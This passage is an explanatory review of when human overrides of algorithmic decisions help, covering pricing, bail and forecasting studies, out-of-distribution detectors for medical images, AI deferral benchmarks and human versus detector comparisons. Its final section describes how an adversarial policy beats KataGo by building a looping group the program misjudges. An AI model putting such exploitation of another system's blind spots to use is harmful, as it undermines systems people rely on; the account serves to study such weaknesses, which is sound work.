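The other company was Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can deepen them. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used software to predict how each manager's price would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. In their first experiment, they blocked the half of the overrides with the worst predictions, which covered about 33,000 products, for randomly chosen groups of products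 for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Sales of the affected products fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. That percentage makes the gain look larger than it was, because some of these products were losing money with the overrides in place.

In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue from the affected products fell by 38%, but profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the overrides with above-median predictions reduced profit. Blocking the others seemed to increase it, though this time the increase could have been due to chance. Accepting every override or accepting none would therefore have wasted money, and software could partly tell the good overrides from the bad ones in advance. However, the predictions rely on the company's existing tools, so they might also block a good override based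 on information those tools lack.

None of these people had the job of looking only for anomalies. The judges overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, and planners at one manufacturer changed 92% of their forecasts. The studies are good evidence against letting people override whenever they disagree, but they don't show how well the same people would do if they could act only on facts as clear as a broken leg.

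### Whose overrides help

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest, and found that the two groups overrode it about equally often and released people at similar rates at every level of risk. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so the difference between judges wasn't just luck.

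To find out whether the better judges knew something the algorithm didn't, the researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from the facts the algorithm already had. Each model shows how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits to those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, apparently because they made good use of extra information, while extra information made the weaker judges do worse than theirs.

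Both groups had much the same extra information, because judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct very well. They were more lenient towards people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict it. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges barely reacted. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues regard this part of their evidence as suggestive.

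In business, too, overrides seem to help most where the system is missing something. A tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, which may be why the car-parts merchants did well with growing products. Zalando's category managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they also set the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one for each. Huelden and colleagues suggest that managers can also help when they have good reason to move a price further in a week than the company allows the algorithm to.

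The evidence on demand planners is mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or low-value cues, and there was little evidence that they made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions and found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and judging the size of reductions, but bad at judging the size of increases.

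Outside pressure can change how often people override a system without making their overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation may also affect decisions by changing how much blame the decision-maker risks. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. A low override rate may therefore show only that reviewers want to avoid blame.

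### Rules for permitting overrides

The simplest rule is that a reviewer must choose a reason from a list before she overrides the system. The list should contain only unmistakable facts that the system doesn't take into account. For the X-ray software, the list might include an image of the wrong body part, a lung that a surgeon has removed and a known fault in the machine. If her reason isn't on the list, she can ask for a second look but can't override the software herself.

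The bail system had a partial version of this rule. The officers who prepared the reports could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason. Angelova and colleagues did not test whether the officers' recommendations were better than the judges' overrides.

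Fildes and colleagues recommend giving demand planners a list of reasons to choose from when they change a forecast, but they didn't test one. Three of the four companies they studied had software in which planners could write notes about their changes. The planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't later explain their own decisions from the notes. A list makes the reasons easy to count, but reviewers can still pick whichever reason is closest, so someone needs to check a sample of the recorded reasons against the files.

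A second rule is to set a minimum size for changes to numerical outputs, because small changes are often just tinkering. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the changes in data they had set aside for testing, the average error rose in three of the four groups in the table above and hardly moved in the fourth. Most of the small downward changes had been improvements, and the worst upward ones were large. Small upward changes were still unreliable. When the retailer's planners made one, sales were above the software's forecast only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

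Requiring a minimum size for overrides therefore saves planners' time but may not improve accuracy. Different limits for upward and downward changes look more promising. Halving every upward change reduced the average error from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer, but halving the downward changes made the forecasts worse. Where software can estimate an override's benefit, as at Zalando, a minimum expected benefit is probably better than a minimum size. For yes-or-no outputs, the equivalent is the probability threshold calculated from the stakes.

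The last rule is to score overrides against what happened later. This requires the organisation to record the system's original output, the reviewer's replacement, her reason and the eventual outcome. With two possible answers and equal stakes, overrides are worth having if more than half of them are right. In the X-ray example only 120 out of 610 were, so a hospital that kept these records would soon notice. A reviewer who is right 55% of the time is much harder to identify. Distinguishing her with reasonable confidence from someone who is right half the time takes about 400 overrides, which would require 20,000 cases if she overrides 2% of them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably rate individual judges. It is usually quicker to pool the overrides of many reviewers and score each reason on the list.

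An override sometimes hides what would have happened without it, as when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released. An organisation can still compare reviewers if it assigns cases to them at random. Where mistakes do little harm, it can also block a random sample of overrides, as Zalando did. Counting overrides still misses the errors that reviewers let through, which is one reason to test reviewers with seeded anomalies.

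Someone also has to act on the scores. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making needless changes to forecasts while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. If overrides made for one reason keep being wrong, the organisation should take that reason off the list and send those cases for a second look.

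## Screening inputs with automated detectors

A list of permitted reasons for overriding the system is useful only if the reviewer sees the cases it describes. Under anomaly-only review, the doctor doesn't open every image, so she could miss a knee X-ray among the chest images. Detector software can search for such cases by scoring how unfamiliar each input is and flagging those above a threshold, so that she looks through a few hundred images instead of 10,000.

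### How detectors score unfamiliarity

Most detectors for image software reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A neural network first turns an image *x* into a long list of numbers, h(x), called its features. From these it computes a raw score for each of the *K* possible answers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

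The simplest detector takes the *highest class probability*,

S(x) = max_k p_k(x),

and treats a low value as a warning. This assumes that the network gives less lopsided probabilities for images unlike its training data, which often isn't so. The probabilities have to add up to 1 even for a knee, and nothing prevents one of the two labels from getting 95%.

The *energy score* uses the raw scores before that conversion:

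E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Suppose a chest X-ray gets raw scores of 10 for "pneumonia" and 7 for "no pneumonia", while a knee X-ray gets 2 and −1. The highest probability is 95% for both images because it depends only on the gap between the raw scores. The energy is about −10 for the chest and −2 for the knee, so energy separates them. Energy helps only if unfamiliar images get low raw scores.

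Other detectors ignore the answers and look at the features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image lies from the nearest class centre:

M(x) = min_k √[(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)].

Here μ_k is the average of the features over the training images with answer *k*, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the image and the average. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, an image at 70 is four standard deviations from the average.

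The *nearest-neighbour distance* compares the image with individual training images instead of averages:

D(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training image. This is useful when a class doesn't form one tidy cluster. If a few of the training images show patients lying in bed, another such image may be far from the class centre but close to those few.

A *conformal p-value* turns any of these scores into something easier to interpret. The developers set aside *n* routine cases that the network did not train on and compute a score *s* for each, with higher meaning stranger. For a new case,

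p(x) = (1 + number of set-aside cases with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If nine of 999 set-aside routine cases are at least as strange as a new case, the new case's p-value is 0.01, meaning that only about 1% of routine cases would look this strange. As long as new routine cases come from the same population as the set-aside ones, flagging every case with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The hit rate has no such guarantee, because even a score unrelated to unfamiliarity produces valid p-values.

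### From a threshold to a queue

Developers can't collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance, so they usually set the threshold using familiar ones. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold that 95% or 99% of correctly classified training images pass. Images held out of training are a safer choice, because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on, and a threshold based on those may flag more new images than intended. Developers with 2,000 held-out chest X-rays could rank them by strangeness and set the threshold at the 100th strangest, for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

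Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 50 of them (0.5%) are unfamiliar. A detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 48 of the 50, along with just under 500 of the 9,950 familiar images. The doctor then has about 545 images to review, and only one in eleven is unfamiliar.

At two minutes an image, the queue takes her about 18 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. If she wants a shorter queue, she has to accept more misses. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of the same width, a stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 83% of the unfamiliar images. Her queue would shrink to about 141 images, 42 of them unfamiliar, and the detector would miss eight unfamiliar images instead of two or three.

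The queue also depends on the base rate. If 5% of the images were unfamiliar instead of 0.5%, the original threshold would flag 950 images, half of them correctly.

### Where detectors succeed and fail

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector in the queue example has an AUC of 0.99 under the bell-curve assumption.

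In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on 78,468 chest images and then gave it X-rays of other body parts. It labelled every one as showing lung disease. An energy score raised the AUC for detecting these images from 0.5 to 0.724, which is poor for a difference anyone can see. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982. The researchers think the network's outputs are based on the assumption that the image shows a chest, whereas its features still contain information that distinguishes chests from other body parts.

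Their own fix was to retrain the network with about 3,000 outside images, half of them X-rays of other body parts and half everyday photographs. The network had to label a healthy chest "no finding" and give an outside image no label at all, not even "no finding". The software rejects any image for which no label reaches its threshold. This raised the AUC to 0.999 and left the network about as good at recognising lung diseases as before. Training with the photographs alone gave an AUC of 0.913. Variety seems to matter more than similarity. After training on children's hand X-rays alone, the network detected other hand X-rays perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.71 on a mixed collection of body parts.

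In eye clinics, software that looks for disease in photographs of the retina may also receive other pictures by mistake. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested a neural network and a much simpler program for catching these pictures on about 61,000 images. The simpler program used 39 hand-made measurements, such as how round the picture is and whether its corners are dark. Both had an AUC of 1.000, and the simpler program took as little as 31 milliseconds per image. Two of the image collections in the "external" test also appear in the list of training sources, so that test may be less independent than it sounds. Even so, it isn't surprising that software can tell retinal photographs from brain scans, because retinal photographs are round and reddish with dark corners.

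All these inputs are far out of distribution. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also tested inputs closer to the training data. It sorted unfamiliar inputs into three groups: images unrelated to the task, images of the right kind that were taken or prepared incorrectly, and properly taken images of diseases absent from the training data. For chest X-rays and retinal photographs, many detectors performed adequately on the first two groups. The second group also included children's chest X-rays, which is mildly encouraging for the earlier example of the four-year-old.

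Cao and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on ten conditions and held back four others: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. No detector did significantly better than chance at telling images of the held-back conditions from the rest. Radiologists look for these serious conditions every day, so a reviewer can be entirely familiar with a kind of image that the software wasn't trained on.

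Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, had somewhat more success with skin diseases. Their classifier covered the 26 most common conditions, which made up about 80% of cases. Another 199 conditions, some with a single example, made up the remaining 20%. Using the highest class probability to spot rare conditions gave an AUC of 0.72. The researchers then trained the network on some rare conditions and tested it on others. Combining five such networks raised the AUC to 0.83. Performance kept improving as they added more rare conditions to the training data, so a larger collection might have helped further.

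An AUC of 0.83 is too low to produce a good review queue. When one of the two error rates (missed rare conditions or false alarms) was 5%, the other was 61%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with this AUC would catch about 19 of the 50 unfamiliar images in the queue example and raise nearly 500 false alarms.

A recent detector for MRI scans shows both results in one system. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to catch unsuitable scans before software uses them to plan radiotherapy. In its example of the danger, a patient had a metal hip that blotted out part of the MRI signal. Software that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans left out bone in that area and added soft tissue that wasn't there. The software's makers don't intend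 it for patients with hip implants. The detector learned only from normal scans. It hides parts of a scan, fills them in with what would normally be there, and measures how surprising the real contents are.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught about 91% of the real anomalies in pelvic scans, including hip implants, cropped images and scans with the wrong settings. Those rates are close to the ones in the queue example. But it missed all five patients with hydrogel spacers, a gel placed next to the rectum, perhaps because the gel looks like normal variation in that area. The two results are not quite consistent, because missing five of the 36 real anomalies would limit the hit rate to 86%. Kadhim and colleagues also warn that each hospital would have to set its own threshold for its scanners and tasks.

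| Detector test | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2020 | Chest X-rays, ten conditions | Four other conditions | No better than chance |
| Roy and colleagues, 2021 | 26 common skin conditions | Rare skin conditions | 0.83 |
| Wollek and colleagues, 2023 | Chest X-rays | Other body parts | 0.999 |
| *A Comparative Study*, 2026 | Retinal photographs | Other images | 1.000 |
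| Kadhim and colleagues, 2026 | Normal pelvic MRI | Implants, cropped or faulty scans | 0.95 |
| Kadhim and colleagues, 2026 | Normal brain MRI | Tumours, signs of surgery, other findings | 0.81 |

The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the two newest studies don't overturn the older pattern, in which detectors do very well on large differences and much less well on subtle ones. The brain result may overstate how well detectors work, because the researchers usually scored the slice of each scan in which the abnormality was largest.

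No score is best everywhere, so an organisation has to test detectors on its own system, preferably with strange inputs that its staff have met. The Mahalanobis distance easily beat the output-based scores on images of knees and hands but lost to the highest class probability on images of skin diseases. Roy and colleagues suspect that some skin conditions had too few images for a reliable estimate of how the features vary. Because strange inputs are useful for testing, Wollek and colleagues advise developers to be careful about removing them from their data.

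### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors that software makes on ordinary cases, and it would flag some right answers. For example, in the vendor's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers gave a radiology model Wilhelm Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand and asked an off-topic question about it. The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.76, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 in a conversation about an ordinary broken ankle, so the lower confidence was only a weak warning, even for an image this old.

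Suppose that the X-ray software is right on 98% of the 10,000 images, and that 30 of its 200 errors are on the 50 unfamiliar ones. The 545-image queue then contains about 28 of those 30 errors, plus eight or nine errors on familiar images that the detector flagged by mistake. More than 160 errors never reach the doctor. The software is right on about 93% of the images in the queue. If she sends the whole queue to a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the specialist corrects about 35 errors but changes about 25 right answers to wrong ones.

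Zhu and colleagues argue that detectors should be graded on whether they reject the images that the classifier gets wrong and pass those it gets right. The usual test instead rewards a detector for passing every image of a familiar kind, including those that the classifier gets wrong. It also tends to leave out familiar objects in unfamiliar form, such as a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog, even though classifiers get some of these right.

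Judging detectors by whether they catch the classifier's errors changes which ones look good. With one common network, the highest class probability did 27.5% worse than a newer method on a standard measure of missed unfamiliar images. When the researchers counted only correctly classified images as familiar, it did 16.6% better than the newer method. They compared nine methods across 45 classifiers of everyday photographs, and none consistently beat the highest class probability by a significant margin at catching the classifier's errors.

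There is a reason why a weak measure of unfamiliarity can be a good measure of error. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, divide the uncertainty of a prediction into three parts:

predictive uncertainty = data uncertainty + model uncertainty + distributional uncertainty.

Data uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a faint shadow that could be pneumonia or nothing. The shadow may be entirely familiar, and more training images wouldn't make it clearer. Model uncertainty comes from what the network has failed to learn about familiar cases, and distributional uncertainty comes from the mismatch between the case and the training data. A low class probability can reflect any of the three, so it is a reasonable sign that the answer may be wrong but an ambiguous sign that the case is unfamiliar.

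The alternative is to predict errors directly. Developers take past cases for which they know the right answer, mark where the system went wrong, and train a second model to estimate the probability of an error in a new case. A reviewer needs this probability, *p*, to compare the harm of a wrong override with the benefit of a right one. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a tool of this general type for breast screening, which rates how reliable the AI's reading of each mammogram is. Researchers at a radiology conference reported that its sensitivity was 93% and that 94.6% of negative results were correct. These figures don't include the false-alarm rate, so they aren't enough to estimate the length of the review queue.

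An error predictor can learn only from errors that someone has found. It may work well on faint shadows, which cause mistakes every week, and fail on the first image that shows a metal hip. It makes sense to pair it with a detector for unusual inputs and to tell the reviewer which of the two flagged the image, because an image of the wrong body part and a borderline pneumonia need different responses. Neither detector replaces monitoring all cases for gradual change.

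### Systems that hand cases back

Instead of relying on a separate detector, a system can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. This is deferral. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes classifiers that abstain on a particular condition when the entropy of their probabilities,

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k,

is above a set limit. With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and about 0.29 when they are 95% and 5%. Yesil reports up to a third fewer errors. That is hard to judge without the share of images handed back, since software that deferred a random third of its cases would also make a third fewer errors.

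Language models often write free text, so there is no fixed list of answers with a probability for each. One solution is to put the same question to the model many times and measure how much its answers vary. For a multiple-choice question with *k* options, the agreement between the repeated answers is

A = 1 − H/log₂ k,

where *H* is now the entropy of the shares of answers that each option received. If all 20 answers to a four-option question are the same, A is 1. If 17 are the same and three agree on another option, it is about 0.70, and if the answers divide evenly it is 0. With free text, software first has to group answers that mean the same thing. This method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it costs 20 times as much as asking once, and it measures consistency. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

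Developers can also tell a model that it may decline. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 language models on questions about radiology reports, including some that the reports did not answer. Models with similar overall scores differed more than twofold in how often they answered an unanswerable question. When the instructions included an example of such a question, 12 of the 13 models declined more often. But three quarters of the answers they withdrew had been largely right, so the models had become more cautious without getting much better at choosing when to decline.

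A model's confidence may also depend little on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text, and found that some answered questions about chest X-rays without using the X-ray. Such a model could be confident about an image of a knee because the question's wording suggests a likely answer.

RadLE 2.0 is the most direct test of deferral. The original version, introduced in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025), compared the accuracy of AI models and radiologists on 50 difficult cases. The best model scored about 30% at first, but models improved quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November 2025, compared with 45% for trainees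 and 83% for qualified radiologists.

The new version has 200 cases, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives its first results, for 16 models. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" is an option. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a confident answer is worth *c* points and has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

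p·c − (1 − p)·c = (2p − 1)·c,

so a confident guess pays only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. That is a lenient standard for medicine, where a confident wrong diagnosis often does more harm than a right one does good.

Even so, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but ranked lower once confidence counted. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on an index of handing over cases, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. This problem was worst among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built specifically for medicine. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium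 or high confidence.

The test's developers plan to keep adding new models, so this ranking may not last. The split between accuracy and deferral matters more to anyone choosing a system. If reviewers will see only the cases a model defers, the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one to buy.

### General-purpose models as screeners

A general-purpose model that accepts images could also serve as the detector for a specialised system. Its training data probably included knees, hip implants and cartoons of dogs, so it might recognise a stray image that a chest X-ray classifier has no label for. This still looks more like a proposal than an established practice. Kadhim and colleagues mention that vision-language models could give a second opinion on scans their detector has already flagged, but they haven't tried it.

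The available evidence gives some reason for caution about relying on models to detect invalid inputs. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on rating mammograms, with "none of the above" as an option. In some trials the researchers supplied a blank picture, an unrelated photograph or no picture at all. When asked how suspicious the mammogram looked in these trials, InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" 75 to 100% of the time. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photograph. MedGemma, a model built for medical use, never did so for the junk image on that question and gave a rating even though there was no mammogram.

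Those models had to detect the problem while answering a question that assumed there was none. A hospital could instead ask a general model what the image shows before passing it to the specialised software, and compare the answer with the order form. That would be a sensible check for knees and blank files. For unseen diseases and other near cases, the hospital would first need to measure the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate on its own images, as with any other detector.

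## People compared with detectors on unfamiliar inputs

A detector that misses a fifth of unfamiliar images may still be the best option available if the doctor would miss half of them. A fair comparison tests both on the same inputs, because some anomalies are easier to spot than others. Among adult chest X-rays, for example, a knee is easier to spot than a four-year-old's chest. Both also need the same information, because a radiologist who can read the order form has an advantage over software that receives only the image. Their false-alarm rates must match too, because either could catch more anomalies by flagging more cases.

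Suppose a doctor flags 60% of unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones, while a detector flags 80% and 10%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the doctor is slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart, despite catching fewer of the unfamiliar ones, because a stricter threshold that cut the detector's false-alarm rate to 2% would also cut its hit rate to about 53%.

Few studies come close to meeting these conditions. Most test either detectors or people, but not both. Many of those that test people ask them to name what an image shows, which is a different task from judging whether the software should be trusted with it.

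### Diseases missing from the training data

The nearest thing to a fair test comes from dermatology. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, describe a 2019 competition in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 magnified photographs of skin. The training images covered eight diagnoses. The test images also included conditions outside those eight, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category called "not trained". Eighteen dermatologists practised on some of the training images and then sorted a sample of the test images into the same nine categories. The table gives the share of images that each group classified correctly:

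| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

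The top three algorithms did better than the experts in five of the nine categories, but the average algorithm was clearly ahead only on moles and basal cell carcinomas. The claim in the study's abstract that the algorithms beat the experts in most categories is therefore true only of the top three.

On the diseases missing from training, the dermatologists were much better than the algorithms. They also did better on a summary measure that takes false alarms into account, so their lead didn't come just from choosing "not trained" more often. But they still got about three quarters of these images wrong.

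The dermatologists might do better with real patients. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, points out that studies like this use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. In a clinic, a dermatologist can also look at the rest of the skin and ask whether the lesion itches. Including that information would make the comparison less fair to the software but more relevant to deciding whether dermatologists or software should do the job.

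The people were also compared with weak algorithms, which were classifiers with an extra "not trained" option rather than the best purpose-built detectors. The 25 best algorithms put only 11% of the untrained images in the "not trained" category, and they put 2 to 8% of the images from each trained category there too, so the label carried very little information. They classified 47% of the untrained images as cancer, most often as basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink and so are many scars and rashes. Teams had little reason to fix this, because all nine categories counted equally in the scoring and a team that ignored "not trained" lost at most a ninth of the marks.

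A better detector might well have beaten the dermatologists. By the earlier estimate, the detector that Roy and colleagues built would catch about 38% of rare skin conditions, compared with 26% for the dermatologists. But the two studies used different images and diseases, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

More recent models have had similar trouble with rare anatomy. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) put simple questions about 200 medical images, such as how many fingers a hand has, to 22 models that accept images and text. Average accuracy was 74% on typical anatomy and 29% on rare variants. When a hand had extra fingers, the models answered "five" 80% of the time. Mentioning in the question that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' accuracy on the rare variants by 5 to 13 percentage points. Letting them answer "unsure" hardly helped, because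 the leading models did so for only 2.5% of the rare variants and 3.1% of the typical images.

Mayer and colleagues describe these variants as unambiguous to clinicians, but they didn't test any clinicians. They also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5, and later ones may do better. Even so, it's hard to believe that a doctor asked to count the fingers would get most of the hands wrong. An extra finger is much closer to a broken leg than an unfamiliar rash is, because anyone who looks for it can be nearly certain it is there.

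### Cases that look ordinary to people

An input can also be unfamiliar to a system without seeming unusual to the person reviewing it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created such inputs by limiting what the AI learned from. In two of their tasks, people used a few facts about a defendant to predict whether they would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. The AI had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 in the first task and at least 26 in the second, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to it. In the third task, people guessed someone's profession from an online biography, and the AI had learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters.

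For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some had no help from the AI, and their accuracy compares with the AI's as follows:

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
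| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The others got various kinds of help, such as seeing the AI's prediction and the facts that most influenced it. On familiar cases they all did worse than the AI alone. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases. In the two tasks about defendants, people sometimes did slightly better than the AI on these cases, but never by a statistically significant margin. In the task about professions, they still did significantly worse.

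The gap shrank mainly because the AI got worse. On pretrial release, its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on the younger defendants, while that of unaided people fell by 5. Neither was then much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The researchers had also chosen the age and length cut-offs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, which gave people a better chance than they might have in practice. Even if a perfect detector had picked out all the young defendants, having a reviewer decide their cases would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

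People should have trusted the AI less on unfamiliar cases, but they didn't do so reliably. In the tasks about defendants, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. With the biographies, they tended to agree with the AI more on the unfamiliar cases. *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, similarly found that people relied on a model more when the inputs were unlike its training data.

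This isn't surprising, because a 22-year-old defendant doesn't look unusual to a reviewer, and she can't know that the AI's training data included none unless someone tells her. A one-line software rule that checks the date of birth catches every such case with no false alarms, provided the date is right, so it makes little sense to rely on people to spot this kind of novelty.

### Anomalies that experts overlook

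Experts can miss even absurd anomalies when they are looking for something else. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye-tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

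The radiologists were doing a demanding search, and nobody had asked them to report anything else. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting a reviewer to notice anomalies while re-judging every case. It is weaker evidence against having reviewers look only for anomalies, which is a different task, and in that respect it slightly supports the proposal.

Knowing what to look for doesn't always help enough, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out the artificial images from a set of 1,280 artificial and 320 real chest X-rays. Two general-purpose image generators had made the artificial ones, which showed common diseases. The radiologists identified 45.0% of the artificial images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones, which corresponds to a d′ of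 about 1.3. They caught 56% of the images generated from a written description, but only 34% of those made by adding a disease to a real X-ray of a healthy chest.

Four fifths of the images were artificial, a far higher share than a hospital would normally see. If 50 images out of 10,000 were artificial and the same rates applied, the radiologists would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 750 real ones, so only about one flag in 35 would be right.

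Wang and colleagues also showed the radiologists some of the fakes they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked the fake in 79% of pairs for one generator and 84% for the other. But they would have got half right by guessing, and a hospital seldom has a matching real image to compare. The study didn't include a detector, so it can't show whether software would do better. The researchers recommend recording where each image came from, for example with digital signatures, a method that works however real the image looks.

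### A fault that amateurs can see

The clearest case of people noticing what a far stronger system misses comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The trained program loses to amateur players, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beats KataGo in more than 97% of games.

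The attacking program builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't respond until it is too late. A human amateur can copy the strategy, which also works against other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's developer, who posts online as lightvector, linked to an explanation on a Go forum. Programs like KataGo seem to learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that fails when the group loops back on itself. Some Go players had noticed years earlier that these programs misjudged such groups, so the attack was new mainly in producing them on purpose.

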